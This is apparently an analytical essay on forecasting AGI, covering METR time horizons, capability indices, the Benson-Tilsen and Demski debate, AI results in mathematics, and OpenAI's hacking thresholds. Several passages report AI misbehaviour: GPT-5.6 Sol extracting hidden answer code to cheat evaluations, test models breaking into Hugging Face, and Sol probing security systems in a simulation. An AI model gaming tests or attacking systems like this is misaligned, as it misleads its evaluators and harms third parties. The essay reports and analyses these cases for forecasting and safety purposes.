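| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR (2026) published the first four results in a January update, before it corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March. Lee (2026) gives the result for Opus 4.6 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

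The growth rate depends on where the trend starts. In the January update, the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 onward, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. At these rates, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. Poleg, who tracks METR's results file, reports later estimated doubling times of about 188 days from 2019 and 129 days from 2023.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. For the period since 2024, METR's old set of 170 tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days, and its new set of 228 gave 89 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so growth between them looked faster.

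Mistakes in the human times seem to matter less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in those times, and the doubling times never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain. If METR's human testers were systematically fast or slow by as much as individual people differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and including them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time. But if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the error would grow with task length and could distort the trend. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

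Doubling the time horizon may also be easier at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) re-analysed 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth since 2024 probably came from crossing this easy range. The easy range can't explain all of the growth, because the horizon rose from one hour to about 12 in the year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling every three to four months. Even with the lowest plausible figure for Opus 4.6, five hours, the horizon doubled about every five months.

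Progress in 2026 was faster than the long-run trend implied. A METR employee writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that this trend, continued from Claude Opus 4.5, implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was at 16 hours or more by May. This error was much smaller than the one forecasters made about the MATH benchmark in 2022, but the trend has been steady only in its direction and rough speed.

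### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. It uses Ho and colleagues' formula, which relates benchmark scores to the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty.

The method estimates ability and difficulty together, because neither is known beforehand. Suppose models A and B were both scored on an easy benchmark, and models B and C on a hard one. A and C have no benchmark in common, but B's scores show how the two benchmarks compare, which allows A to be compared with C. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. They estimated the abilities and difficulties that came closest to reproducing those scores.

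Abilities rose steadily over time, though nothing in the method forces them to, since it doesn't use release dates or computing power. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch publishes the index on a different scale, on which the best score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024.

The index also agrees fairly well with METR's horizons. Ho and colleagues used some of the models to derive a conversion from ability to horizon, and its results correlated closely with METR's measurements (an *R*² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which is within METR's range. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because both measures rely heavily on tasks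 a computer can mark.

Ho and colleagues tested how well their method forecasts by fitting a straight line to the best models up to September 2024 and extending it over the following year. The forecast was slightly too low. They had deliberately chosen a difficult cut-off, just before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and every model that raised the record afterwards was a reasoning model. The forecast came close despite this change in methods, whereas on ARC-AGI-1 the same change produced a jump that nobody could have extrapolated from earlier language models.

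The test is limited because Ho and colleagues made the forecast after the event, it covered only one year, and it predicted the index rather than what the models would be able to do. When they fitted two straight lines instead of one, the best fit had a bend in April 2024, after which abilities grew about twice as fast as before.

They also tested how well the index detects a sudden acceleration. In simulated data, it usually detected a doubling of speed within two to three months, but it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Even if the index never missed a real acceleration, a detection would raise a 10% probability of acceleration to only about 23%.

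Growth in the index may have sped up again. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before relies partly on Anthropic's own version of the index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores since October 2025 have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's reservations, that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the gain, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

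### Above 16 hours

METR's measure works only if the test includes tasks that the model can't do. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not confidently estimate its limit. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The human time is also only an estimate for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

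Cheating makes the problem worse. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, which was so wide because several of the long tasks had no data left.

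METR didn't consider any of these numbers robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was sensible, but because METR used the trend to interpret the measurement, the result can't count as further evidence for the trend. A real jump in ability would be easy to dismiss in the same way.

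### From a trend to a date

A rising line gives a date for AGI only if someone says which value on it counts as AGI. With a chosen value, the calculation is simple:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings. Suppose the required task would take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings.

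| Doubling time | Time needed | Date, counting from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 years | early 2028 |
| 4 months | 2.3 years | autumn 2028 |
| 7 months | 4.1 years | mid-2030 |

Ho and colleagues' forecast falls within this range. They extended their line to October 2028 and converted the result into a horizon of 17 weeks. Judging by their formula, these are probably 168-hour weeks, so the horizon would be longer than a working year. Their interval is wide, running from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

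The forecast date also depends on the choice of a working year as the required horizon. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, used to require a horizon of three years in his forecasts and now requires one. That removes about 1.6 doublings and brings the date forward by about five months at the fastest rate in the table, or eleven months at the slowest, even if no AI does better on any test. He may have had good reasons for the change, but they can't have come from the trend itself.

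Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would add about two doublings, if the ratio for Mythos Preview is typical. Requiring a 40-year career's worth of work instead of one year's would add more than five doublings, which would take between 1.3 and 3.1 years. Because the horizon grows exponentially, large disagreements about the threshold change the predicted date by only a few years. This is a strength of the method, as long as the growth continues and some horizon is enough for AGI.

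Probably no time horizon on METR's tasks would be long enough to show that a system is AGI. A system could complete year-long programming projects and still be unable to do the work of a lawyer or a nurse manager, so it wouldn't meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI. The usual reply is that such a system could automate AI research, which would then produce the missing abilities. Forecasters who set a threshold on that basis are making an assumption about how AI research works, and they have to defend it separately.

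Nobody has identified the AGI value on Epoch's index either. The same problem affects perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed as a measure in November 2026. Perplexity is another way of expressing training loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose between two equally likely ones. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training, which this measure leaves out. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity.

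*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that one more unit on a measure of AI ability need not be the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale, whereas a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. If so, a straight line on one chart could be a curve on another, equally reasonable one. Fithian's result is an example, since a tenfold increase in task length meant different things at different lengths. People can still extrapolate METR's own numbers, but the objection is a good reason not to treat a steady line as proof that intelligence is growing steadily.

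### Will the growth continue?

Forecasters can also examine what causes a trend, which can lead them to expect it to slow down or speed up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, predicts that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers achieved much of the recent gain by rapidly increasing the share of their computing power that they use for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. A hypothetical developer that uses 1% of its computing power this way can increase that share tenfold only twice before it reaches 100%.

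Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers the opposite possibility, that AI speeds up AI research and the resulting AI speeds it up further. A naive extrapolation of this leads to superintelligence within a year. Even a mild version would bring the dates forward. If the next doubling of the horizon takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the seven doublings to a working year take 21 months instead of 28.

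The evidence so far points more to acceleration than to slowing, but it comes from a narrow range of tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster growth in three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. A fourth measure didn't show acceleration, but there was too little early data to be sure.

### Benson-Tilsen's question about unfamiliar tasks

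Even if the trend continues on METR's tasks, Benson-Tilsen asks why anyone should expect it to continue on tasks unlike those AI has already mastered. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written exchange with a researcher who leans towards earlier dates, he asks what justifies the induction he thinks people are relying on: AI systems keep succeeding at new tasks, so although they may still do much worse at truly novel ones, current research will soon produce systems that succeed at those too.

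Two theories could each explain why METR's time horizon doubles every few months. One is that AI is becoming better at thinking in general, and the other is that it is becoming better at longer and longer tasks of the kinds developers can train it on. We can't use the trend to determine which theory is right, however steady it is.

The other researcher concedes that a model that only imitates human writing could stop improving near the human level, so past progress from school-level to graduate-level writing is no reason to expect more. But developers have twice changed their methods in ways that raised the limit. Training on human ratings lets a model improve as long as people can tell a better answer from a worse one, even if they couldn't have written the better one. Training on problems with checkable answers removes the need for human judgement on those problems. He expects more changes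 like these, and points out that developers can keep trying when an idea fails. He adds that AI could still have weaknesses and help fix them, if it becomes good enough at research to speed up the search for solutions.

These are better reasons to expect growth to continue than the trend line alone, because they include a possible mechanism. But expecting methods to change again is another induction, based on two cases. The argument about research also depends on AI being good at the unfamiliar parts of research, which is part of what Benson-Tilsen doubts.

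Data from outside the benchmarks can help decide between the theories. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, though from very different starting levels. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its agents complete real research tasks at the company. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Their October rate on the longer tasks was higher than their March rate on the shorter ones, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter to a third of the time roughly doubled or more in seven months.

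The same figures look worse at higher reliability. Naam estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's tasks and nine minutes for Google's, respectively 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates based on Epoch's index. Closing a gap of that size would take only about five doublings, or one to three years of growth. But he finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts, and if that continues, the gap will widen. Both results could be right, because agents can get better at long tasks while failing at some short ones. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models.

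METR has begun to test work that depends more on judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents its new results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. In one new task, models had to design tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, and the researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

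These results support Benson-Tilsen's view that success at checkable tasks doesn't carry over automatically, but they are much weaker evidence about how long the weakness will last. A count of zero useful designs has the same floor effect as the zeros on ARC-AGI-2. The philosophy task could be more informative because models can approach human performance gradually, and the next few models' scores would show whether they do.

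## The dispute over new ideas as the test for AGI

Benson-Tilsen expects AI to keep improving at tasks that developers can train it to do, but he doesn't think this brings AGI much closer unless AI can also form new concepts, as scientists and small children do. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he expects people to make the first AGI by combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence, such as search and learning from errors. He thinks, though not very strongly, that some of these ideas are still missing. Such ideas tend to come from a few exceptional thinkers, and many build on earlier ones, so hiring more researchers speeds up their discovery only a little.

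In July 2025 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen published his long written exchange with Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher who expected powerful AI much sooner than he did. They agreed that the models of the time did badly on truly novel problems, but disagreed about how much that mattered.

### What a good answer shows

Suppose someone correctly explains that a prime is a whole number above 1 that isn't the product of two smaller whole numbers, and a listener asks what would happen if only even numbers existed. The numbers 2, 6 and 18 would then all be prime, because none of them is the product of two even numbers. Since 36 is both 6 × 6 and 2 × 18, a number could have more than one set of prime factors. A person who understands primes can work this out without having thought about it before.

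Benson-Tilsen thinks people who talk sensibly about a mathematical object can usually recognise it in a new setting, add or remove a property, and tell which facts still hold. He thinks a language model can produce the same sentences without these abilities. It can combine its concepts in new ways, but it can't reshape them to fit a new context, and it stops recognising new analogies well before a person would. The even-number puzzle is a poor test of these abilities because it appears in textbooks, so a model may have read the answer.

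He compares language models to search engines. Someone who didn't know that people had written the text a search engine finds might think computers had learned to write excellent poems, when they had only learned to find them. Search engines are an extreme case, since he accepts that language models do more than retrieve text. But the example shows why he wants people to revise their view of the task as well as their view of the AI.

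Demski had seen something similar. He could have a long, accurate conversation with a language model about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the theory in a slightly new way. Its proofs of new theorems looked plausible but assumed what they were meant to prove. In newer models, the mistakes were just harder to spot.

He suspected that training was partly to blame. Developers reward models for doing what the user asks, so a model asked for a proof may produce something that looks like one even when it doesn't have one. If so, a bad proof doesn't necessarily mean that the model can't reason about the subject. He hadn't tried the category-theory conversation with a reasoning model, so his experience is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

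Nick Tarleton, who commented on the 2023 essay, agreed that models often don't behave like a person who understands a subject, but added that they often don't behave like a person who fails to understand it, either. This is a good reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from a model's failures as well as its successes. A person who makes an elementary mistake in algebra probably can't do advanced algebra, but a language model that makes the same mistake sometimes can.

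### New concepts at a scientist's rate

Adele Lopez, another commenter, asked Benson-Tilsen what a language model could do within three years that would make him expect AGI much sooner. She suggested solving a mathematical problem by introducing a new definition that people found useful.

He replied that this wasn't enough without more context. A short program could print definitions of the form "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q". With a list of 100 properties, it would print 9,900 definitions, and he guessed that some would be new and useful. He would be impressed if a model had been the first to produce one of the standard notions of curvature.

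Lopez also suggested learning an unfamiliar concept from a few examples as a test. Benson-Tilsen thought a model could probably already learn a category such as "red and smaller than a microwave" and sort new objects into it. But that category only combines two ideas the model already has.

Ben Pace proposed measuring new ideas by their adoption. He took the essay to imply that, for three years, no language model would produce a new concept that more than 10% of people in some field used, or that appeared in a widely cited paper. Benson-Tilsen roughly agreed but worried about cases in which a model had helped only a little. He would think AGI was substantially nearer if a model produced new concepts at about the rate and quality of a human scientist, in a field that needed them. This standard rules out the program that prints definitions on quality and a single lucky find on rate.

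### A model that had never heard of angular momentum

Benson-Tilsen's example of a truly new concept was angular momentum, which measures how much rotational motion something has. When a planet or comet is at its nearest or farthest point from the sun, its angular momentum equals mass × speed × distance from the sun. This quantity stays the same throughout the orbit, so if a comet's nearest point is half as far from the sun as its farthest point, the comet moves twice as fast at the nearest point. The same concept also explains the spin of an ice skater and much else.

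He imagined removing every mention of angular momentum from a model's training data, but keeping the material on momentum and rotation. He would be surprised and impressed if the model could then answer questions about angular momentum correctly after seeing some examples and having time to think. He thought the experiment might be possible, at great cost.

In 2025 Tarleton replied that he expected a near-future reasoning model to succeed. He thought a model given several problems involving angular momentum would notice the same combination of position and momentum in all of them, and could then answer questions about that combination.

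Benson-Tilsen said he wouldn't be very surprised by that either, and called his example "very underspecified/confused". The combination Tarleton had in mind uses the cross product, a way of multiplying two directed quantities. People worked on angular momentum in detail long before anyone developed the cross product explicitly, so a model that has it starts with a tool the discoverers lacked. But if the experimenter removes the cross product too, it isn't clear what else they have to remove. Benson-Tilsen concluded that most concepts are large and have a long history, with no clear moment at which they were new.

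His retraction was fair, and it weakens the proposed test more than he acknowledges. Anyone testing concept formation has to specify which ideas the AI starts with, and he found that he couldn't do this even for a famous idea from physics. Developers could avoid deleting anything by training a model only on text from before a discovery. But far less text exists from before 1700 than current models learn from, so the model could fail just because it had too little data.

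### Three predictions and a loophole

Around the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, advised Benson-Tilsen to say more precisely what AI wouldn't be able to do soon. Benson-Tilsen gave three examples, which he later described as things language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

- come up on their own with many mathematical concepts as interesting and relevant as those of human mathematicians
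- do insightful science on their own
- match current language models after learning from 300 times less data

The third is the easiest to measure. Suppose a current model learned from 15 trillion words. One three-hundredth of that is 50 billion, still about 19 times what someone would read in 60 years at eight hours a day and 250 words a minute. He later thought he should perhaps have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less instead of 300.

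Even this prediction has a loophole, because developers could train a small model to copy the internal activity of a large one. The small model would need little data of its own, but the large model would already have done most of the learning. Benson-Tilsen would say that this missed the point of the prediction, and he expected people to accuse him of changing his criteria.

He also objected to the demand for a checkable prediction, arguing that people constantly make sound judgements they can't reduce to a rule, such as whether a defendant intended a crime. He added that an easily scored test is likely to make AI look better than it is, because developers train AI on such tasks. Greenblatt still thought he could have been more specific.

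Benson-Tilsen is right that a judgement doesn't need a formula. But courts settle beforehand who will judge a case and what question they must answer. A test of new concepts could work similarly. Mathematicians could first agree how highly the AI's definitions had to score, then rate new definitions from AI systems and from recent papers without knowing which were which. They would still disagree about some definitions, but nobody could change the standard after seeing the results.

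Another commenter suggested a fairly precise test, in which the AI would have to solve more than 95% of International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It would start with only the basic axioms of set theory, never having seen a human proof, problem or mathematical library. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this would be "really crazy to see", and thought it would probably show that the AI could form interesting concepts. He was much less sure that a score just above 25% would show this, because some problems may need few new concepts.

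The gold medals of 2025 don't meet this standard, because the models had learned from human mathematics. Benson-Tilsen had said he expected AI to do very impressive things on what he calls "algebraic" problems, in which most of the work is manipulating ideas one already has. He also admitted that he could be wrong about how algebraic a given problem is. So if an AI solves a problem that he thought needed new concepts, he can conclude that it was more algebraic than it looked. This may be correct, but he needs a way to judge how algebraic a problem is that doesn't depend on whether an AI solved it.

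A commenter on the 2025 exchange gave a clearer standard. The commenter doubted that AGI was near because AI was so bad at acting on its own, but said they would change their mind if AI could do realistic software tasks that take people 8 to 16 hours. Within a year, METR's time horizons had reached that range. People can still dispute whether the standard has been met, because AI does much worse on tasks from companies' real work than on METR's tasks, which may not count as realistic.

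The commenter Raemon questioned whether forming concepts is a separate ability. He thought creativity is mostly combining existing concepts, and that very clever people are faster, know more useful concepts and search among them better. He thought language models had most of this, but were poor at noticing when their thinking had gone wrong and at following a plan for a long time. Benson-Tilsen replied that we can learn little about what intelligence is from the differences between clever and ordinary people, because nearly every child has almost all of it. He argued that a child learns what a chair is largely without copying anyone, and only then learns the word.

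### Demski's reasons for expecting it sooner

Demski's first reason was that laboratories had changed their methods when the old ones stopped giving enough improvement. By his count this happened about once every two years, which would leave time for only one or two more changes before AI started to speed up research considerably, and those would have to be enough.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that technology often progresses through a series of methods. He compares the usual extrapolation to seeing the number of horses pulling a carriage double from one to two to four to eight, and predicting that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. People did eventually build much more powerful vehicles, but they needed engines. Similarly, he expects AI to keep improving but thinks AGI needs ideas that today's laboratories aren't working on.

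Demski also thought that AI could learn to manage with less data. He cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person learns from. With changes to the design and repeated passes through the data, such models had reached the level of GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that GPT-2 was much worse than current models. Demski replied that he used to think this kind of network couldn't reach even that level. Since the researchers had small budgets, he guessed that a large laboratory might reach the level of GPT-4, which would be a big step towards disproving the third of Benson-Tilsen's predictions.

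Demski and Benson-Tilsen also disagreed about a more direct sign of concept formation. Demski described a paper in which a model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write out the function. For example, if 2 gives 7 and 3 gives 10, the model might write that the rule is to multiply by 3 and add 1. Benson-Tilsen thought the model had only attached a name to concepts it already had. Demski worried that people would keep redefining creativity as whatever AI couldn't do yet.

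His strongest argument was that AI doesn't need to be very creative to speed up AI research, because people can still supply the ideas, which often take years to carry out. In one field, he said, a professor's overall vision might take several generations of students 30 years to implement. If AI could do this in weeks, researchers could try every neglected idea and learn from the results much sooner.

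Benson-Tilsen agreed that AI could speed up research, but doubted that it would more than double the rate of progress towards AGI. His reason is a standard result about bottlenecks:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster it makes that share. If AI makes half the work 50 times faster, the whole project goes 1.96 times as fast. Making that half 500 times faster raises the figure only to 1.996, because people still do the other half at their old speed. If *p* is 95%, however, the project's speed can approach 20 times the original.

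The disagreement is therefore largely about *p*. Demski thinks most of the work is carrying out ideas and combining published ones. Benson-Tilsen thinks the important part is having ideas of a kind that most researchers never have. Neither has measured this, and measuring how fast laboratories do their current work wouldn't settle it, because Benson-Tilsen doubts that this is the work AGI needs.

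They did identify one question whose answer might change their minds, which was whether training can teach a model how people discover things. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that mathematicians rarely write down their false starts or the small decisions that led to a proof, so a model trained on finished proofs gets only the results. Demski replied that models also learn by trying to solve problems. He expected that a model trained to prove harder and harder theorems would eventually have to invent new abstractions while reasoning, because it couldn't improve any other way.

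### 1% or 30% by 2030

The two men were estimating slightly different events. Benson-Tilsen meant an AI that affects the world in the way humanity has. Demski was willing to call 2025's models AGI, and gave his probabilities for AI that can do almost anything better than people.

| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen, 2023 | AGI within about 10 to 15 years | 3% to 10% |
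| Benson-Tilsen, 2023 | AGI in the 45 or so years after that | 40% to 45% |
| Benson-Tilsen, 2025 | AGI by 2030 from the kind of work laboratories were doing | under 4% |
| Benson-Tilsen, 2025 | AGI by the end of 2030 | about 0.5% to 1% |
| Demski, before and early in the exchange | Superhuman AI by 2029 or 2030 | 50% to 60% |
| Demski, end of the exchange | Superhuman AI before 2030 | about 30% |

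Demski lowered his estimate after considering the steps that would have to happen in time. He gave no more than a 10% chance that the planned growth in computing power would be enough without other changes. If superhuman AI hadn't arrived by 2030, he would expect it to take much longer, because companies couldn't keep increasing their computing power about 3.5-fold a year.

Benson-Tilsen didn't understand how Demski could be even 30% confident. He said that someone can predict a bridge will be finished within a few years only if they know what building it involves and have seen the main parts work. But he thought anyone who gave AGI by 2029 less than a 0.05% chance was overconfident, unless they knew something decisive.

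If 2030 passes without such an AI, that will be only weak evidence for Benson-Tilsen, because someone who gave its arrival by then a 1% chance would score only about half a bit better than someone who gave it 30%. If it does arrive by then, Demski would score nearly five bits better. We will therefore probably learn more about their dispute from what AI can do in the meantime.

### AI on unsolved problems

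Mathematics is a good place to look for new ideas from AI because people can check a proof even if they can't see how the AI found it. The best-known result of 2026 concerns the mathematician Paul Erdős's question of how to arrange a given number of points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are the same distance apart. With four points, the corners of a square give four such pairs, but two equilateral triangles joined along one side give five. For large numbers of points, Erdős proposed a construction that he thought was essentially the best possible.

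The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* describes how an unreleased AI model proved Erdős wrong by finding a better arrangement of points. The model can't have copied the answer from its training data if nobody had found it before. The answer also went against what most people expected, and that kind of originality is surprising on Benson-Tilsen's account. But some people suggest that Erdős's reputation had led mathematicians to look in the wrong direction. If so, the problem may have needed less ingenuity than its long history would lead one to expect. The model also answered a question that a person had asked, and a better arrangement of points isn't necessarily a new concept.

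OpenAI then gave an early version of Astra ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. According to Willison (2026), the company claims to have solved each one for less than $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. It also published versions of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone can run this check without trusting OpenAI, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

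Checking proofs in Lean doesn't show how often the model failed. Willison points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The model could have solved all ten problems it tried for under $20,000, or 1% of 1,000 problems for up to $2 million. Either would be an achievement, but they would lead to very different conclusions about whether the model works at anything like a scientist's rate.

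First Proof, an earlier test by mathematicians from several universities, avoids this problem because it has a fixed number of questions. Anthropic (2026) describes it as ten research-level problems whose solutions the proposers already knew. By its own count, OpenAI solved six. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, warned that it matters a lot how the problems were solved. Solving a problem alone is better evidence of a model's ability than solving it with expert guidance.

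The same roundup covers a physics result in which AI helped find a simple formula. Researchers reported that they had already used the approach to calculate how gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, interact. People identified the problem, and the model simplified and generalised the expressions. Anthropic asks whether this would work in areas where the expressions have less algebraic structure. Benson-Tilsen had made much the same distinction between manipulating existing ideas and forming new ones.

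People also told the models what kind of result was worth finding. When Anthropic used Claude to look for weaknesses in cryptography, it said in its prompts that it wanted hard findings, not "low hanging fruit". A scientist with good judgement wouldn't usually need to be told this, so the discovery isn't clear evidence that the model can do insightful science on its own.

The total amount of mathematics has grown too. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that submissions of new papers have doubled in some areas in less than a year. It concludes that AI has probably accelerated mathematical discovery, but that the value of these papers is hard to measure. Like the output of the program that prints definitions, the number of papers can rise quickly without anyone having a better idea.

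Some critics think that more results of this kind will never amount to a scientific revolution. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* presents AI researcher Zahavy's argument that language models lack the physical experience from which new principles come. He cites Einstein, who imagined a person in free fall no longer feeling gravity, and concluded from such physical images that a person inside an accelerating lift could not tell acceleration from gravity. The example shows that imagining physical sensations can help, but not that every new principle requires it. Many concepts in modern mathematics have no obvious connection with bodily sensation.

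### What each side would have to concede

Benson-Tilsen would have to concede that AI can now do more original mathematics than he seemed to expect. In 2023 he said he would be pretty impressed if a language model could reliably tell valid proofs from invalid ones across mathematics. A model that proves several long-unsolved results, with a computer checking the steps, has made considerable progress towards that. He can still say that the problems were algebraic. But if he says this about every problem AI solves, and can't name in advance any unsolved problems he thinks are not algebraic, his view no longer predicts anything about mathematics.

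Demski's side would have to concede that none of these results meets Benson-Tilsen's standard. In each case people chose the problem or the kind of result they wanted, and the model found a proof, a construction, a formula or a flaw. An AI that is extremely good at using existing concepts but rarely forms new ones could produce these results. Such an AI would be enough for Demski's argument about faster research, but only if the remaining human work is a small share of the total, which a list of solved problems can't establish.

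Counting how many people adopt a concept, as Pace suggests, could provide better evidence. If mathematicians began to build on definitions that an AI had introduced unprompted, Benson-Tilsen would find it hard to call the AI's work manipulation of existing ideas. But researchers can take years to adopt a concept, and by then an AI that already forms concepts as well as a scientist may have become an AGI. Even if concept formation is the right test, it would probably give little advance warning.

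## Developers' warning thresholds for hacking and AI research

AI companies already use sequences of tests to warn them of dangerous abilities, though not to detect AGI. Each sequence covers one ability, such as hacking or AI research, and the company says beforehand what it will do if a model reaches a certain level. This is close to Grace's idea that people can build an alarm by agreeing in advance what should set it off.

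### How a threshold works

A developer first describes an ability it considers dangerous. OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, have a "Critical" level for hacking, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach it. One is to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

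Testers begin with easier tasks. If a model can't break into an undefended practice network, it almost certainly can't break into a well-protected one, provided the testers gave it good software and enough time. If it does break into the practice network, the company can no longer rule out the more dangerous ability, but hasn't shown that the model has it. Passing an AI-complete test, by contrast, was supposed to prove that a system had the ability in question.

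The company also needs a safety margin, because models keep improving between tests and safeguards take time to build. Suppose the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every *d* months, and *m* months can pass between a model becoming able to pass the warning test and the safeguards being ready. The tasks in the warning test should then be shorter than the dangerous ones by at least this factor:

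margin = 2^(*m* ÷ *d*)

If the dangerous attack would take an expert 40 hours and *m* is six months, a doubling time of eight months gives a margin of 1.7, so the alarm should go off when models can do 24-hour tasks. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it should go off at about 17 hours, and with two months, at five hours, so a margin based on last year's trend can be much too small if progress speeds up.

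### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as "High" in hacking, the level below Critical. On 7 August the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days. On 18 August OpenAI still called the evidence preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level.

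Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known security flaws. Its training data may have included information about those flaws, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests led by experts, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system, and produced working attacks. OpenAI made the final judgement itself.

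The sequence gave about seven months' warning counting from High, but only 25 days counting from the announcement that Critical was possible. OpenAI used the time to delay parts of Astra's development and strengthen its safeguards, which it then judged good enough for release. 25 days may be enough for a company that controls the model, but a hospital that has to replace old software probably needs much longer.

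Serious harm also occurred below the Critical level. In July, OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical. Harm depends on what a model tries to do as well as on how good it is at hacking. In a simulation OpenAI built after the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to get at the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, while Astra, which is better at hacking, never did.

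### Two trends that didn't last

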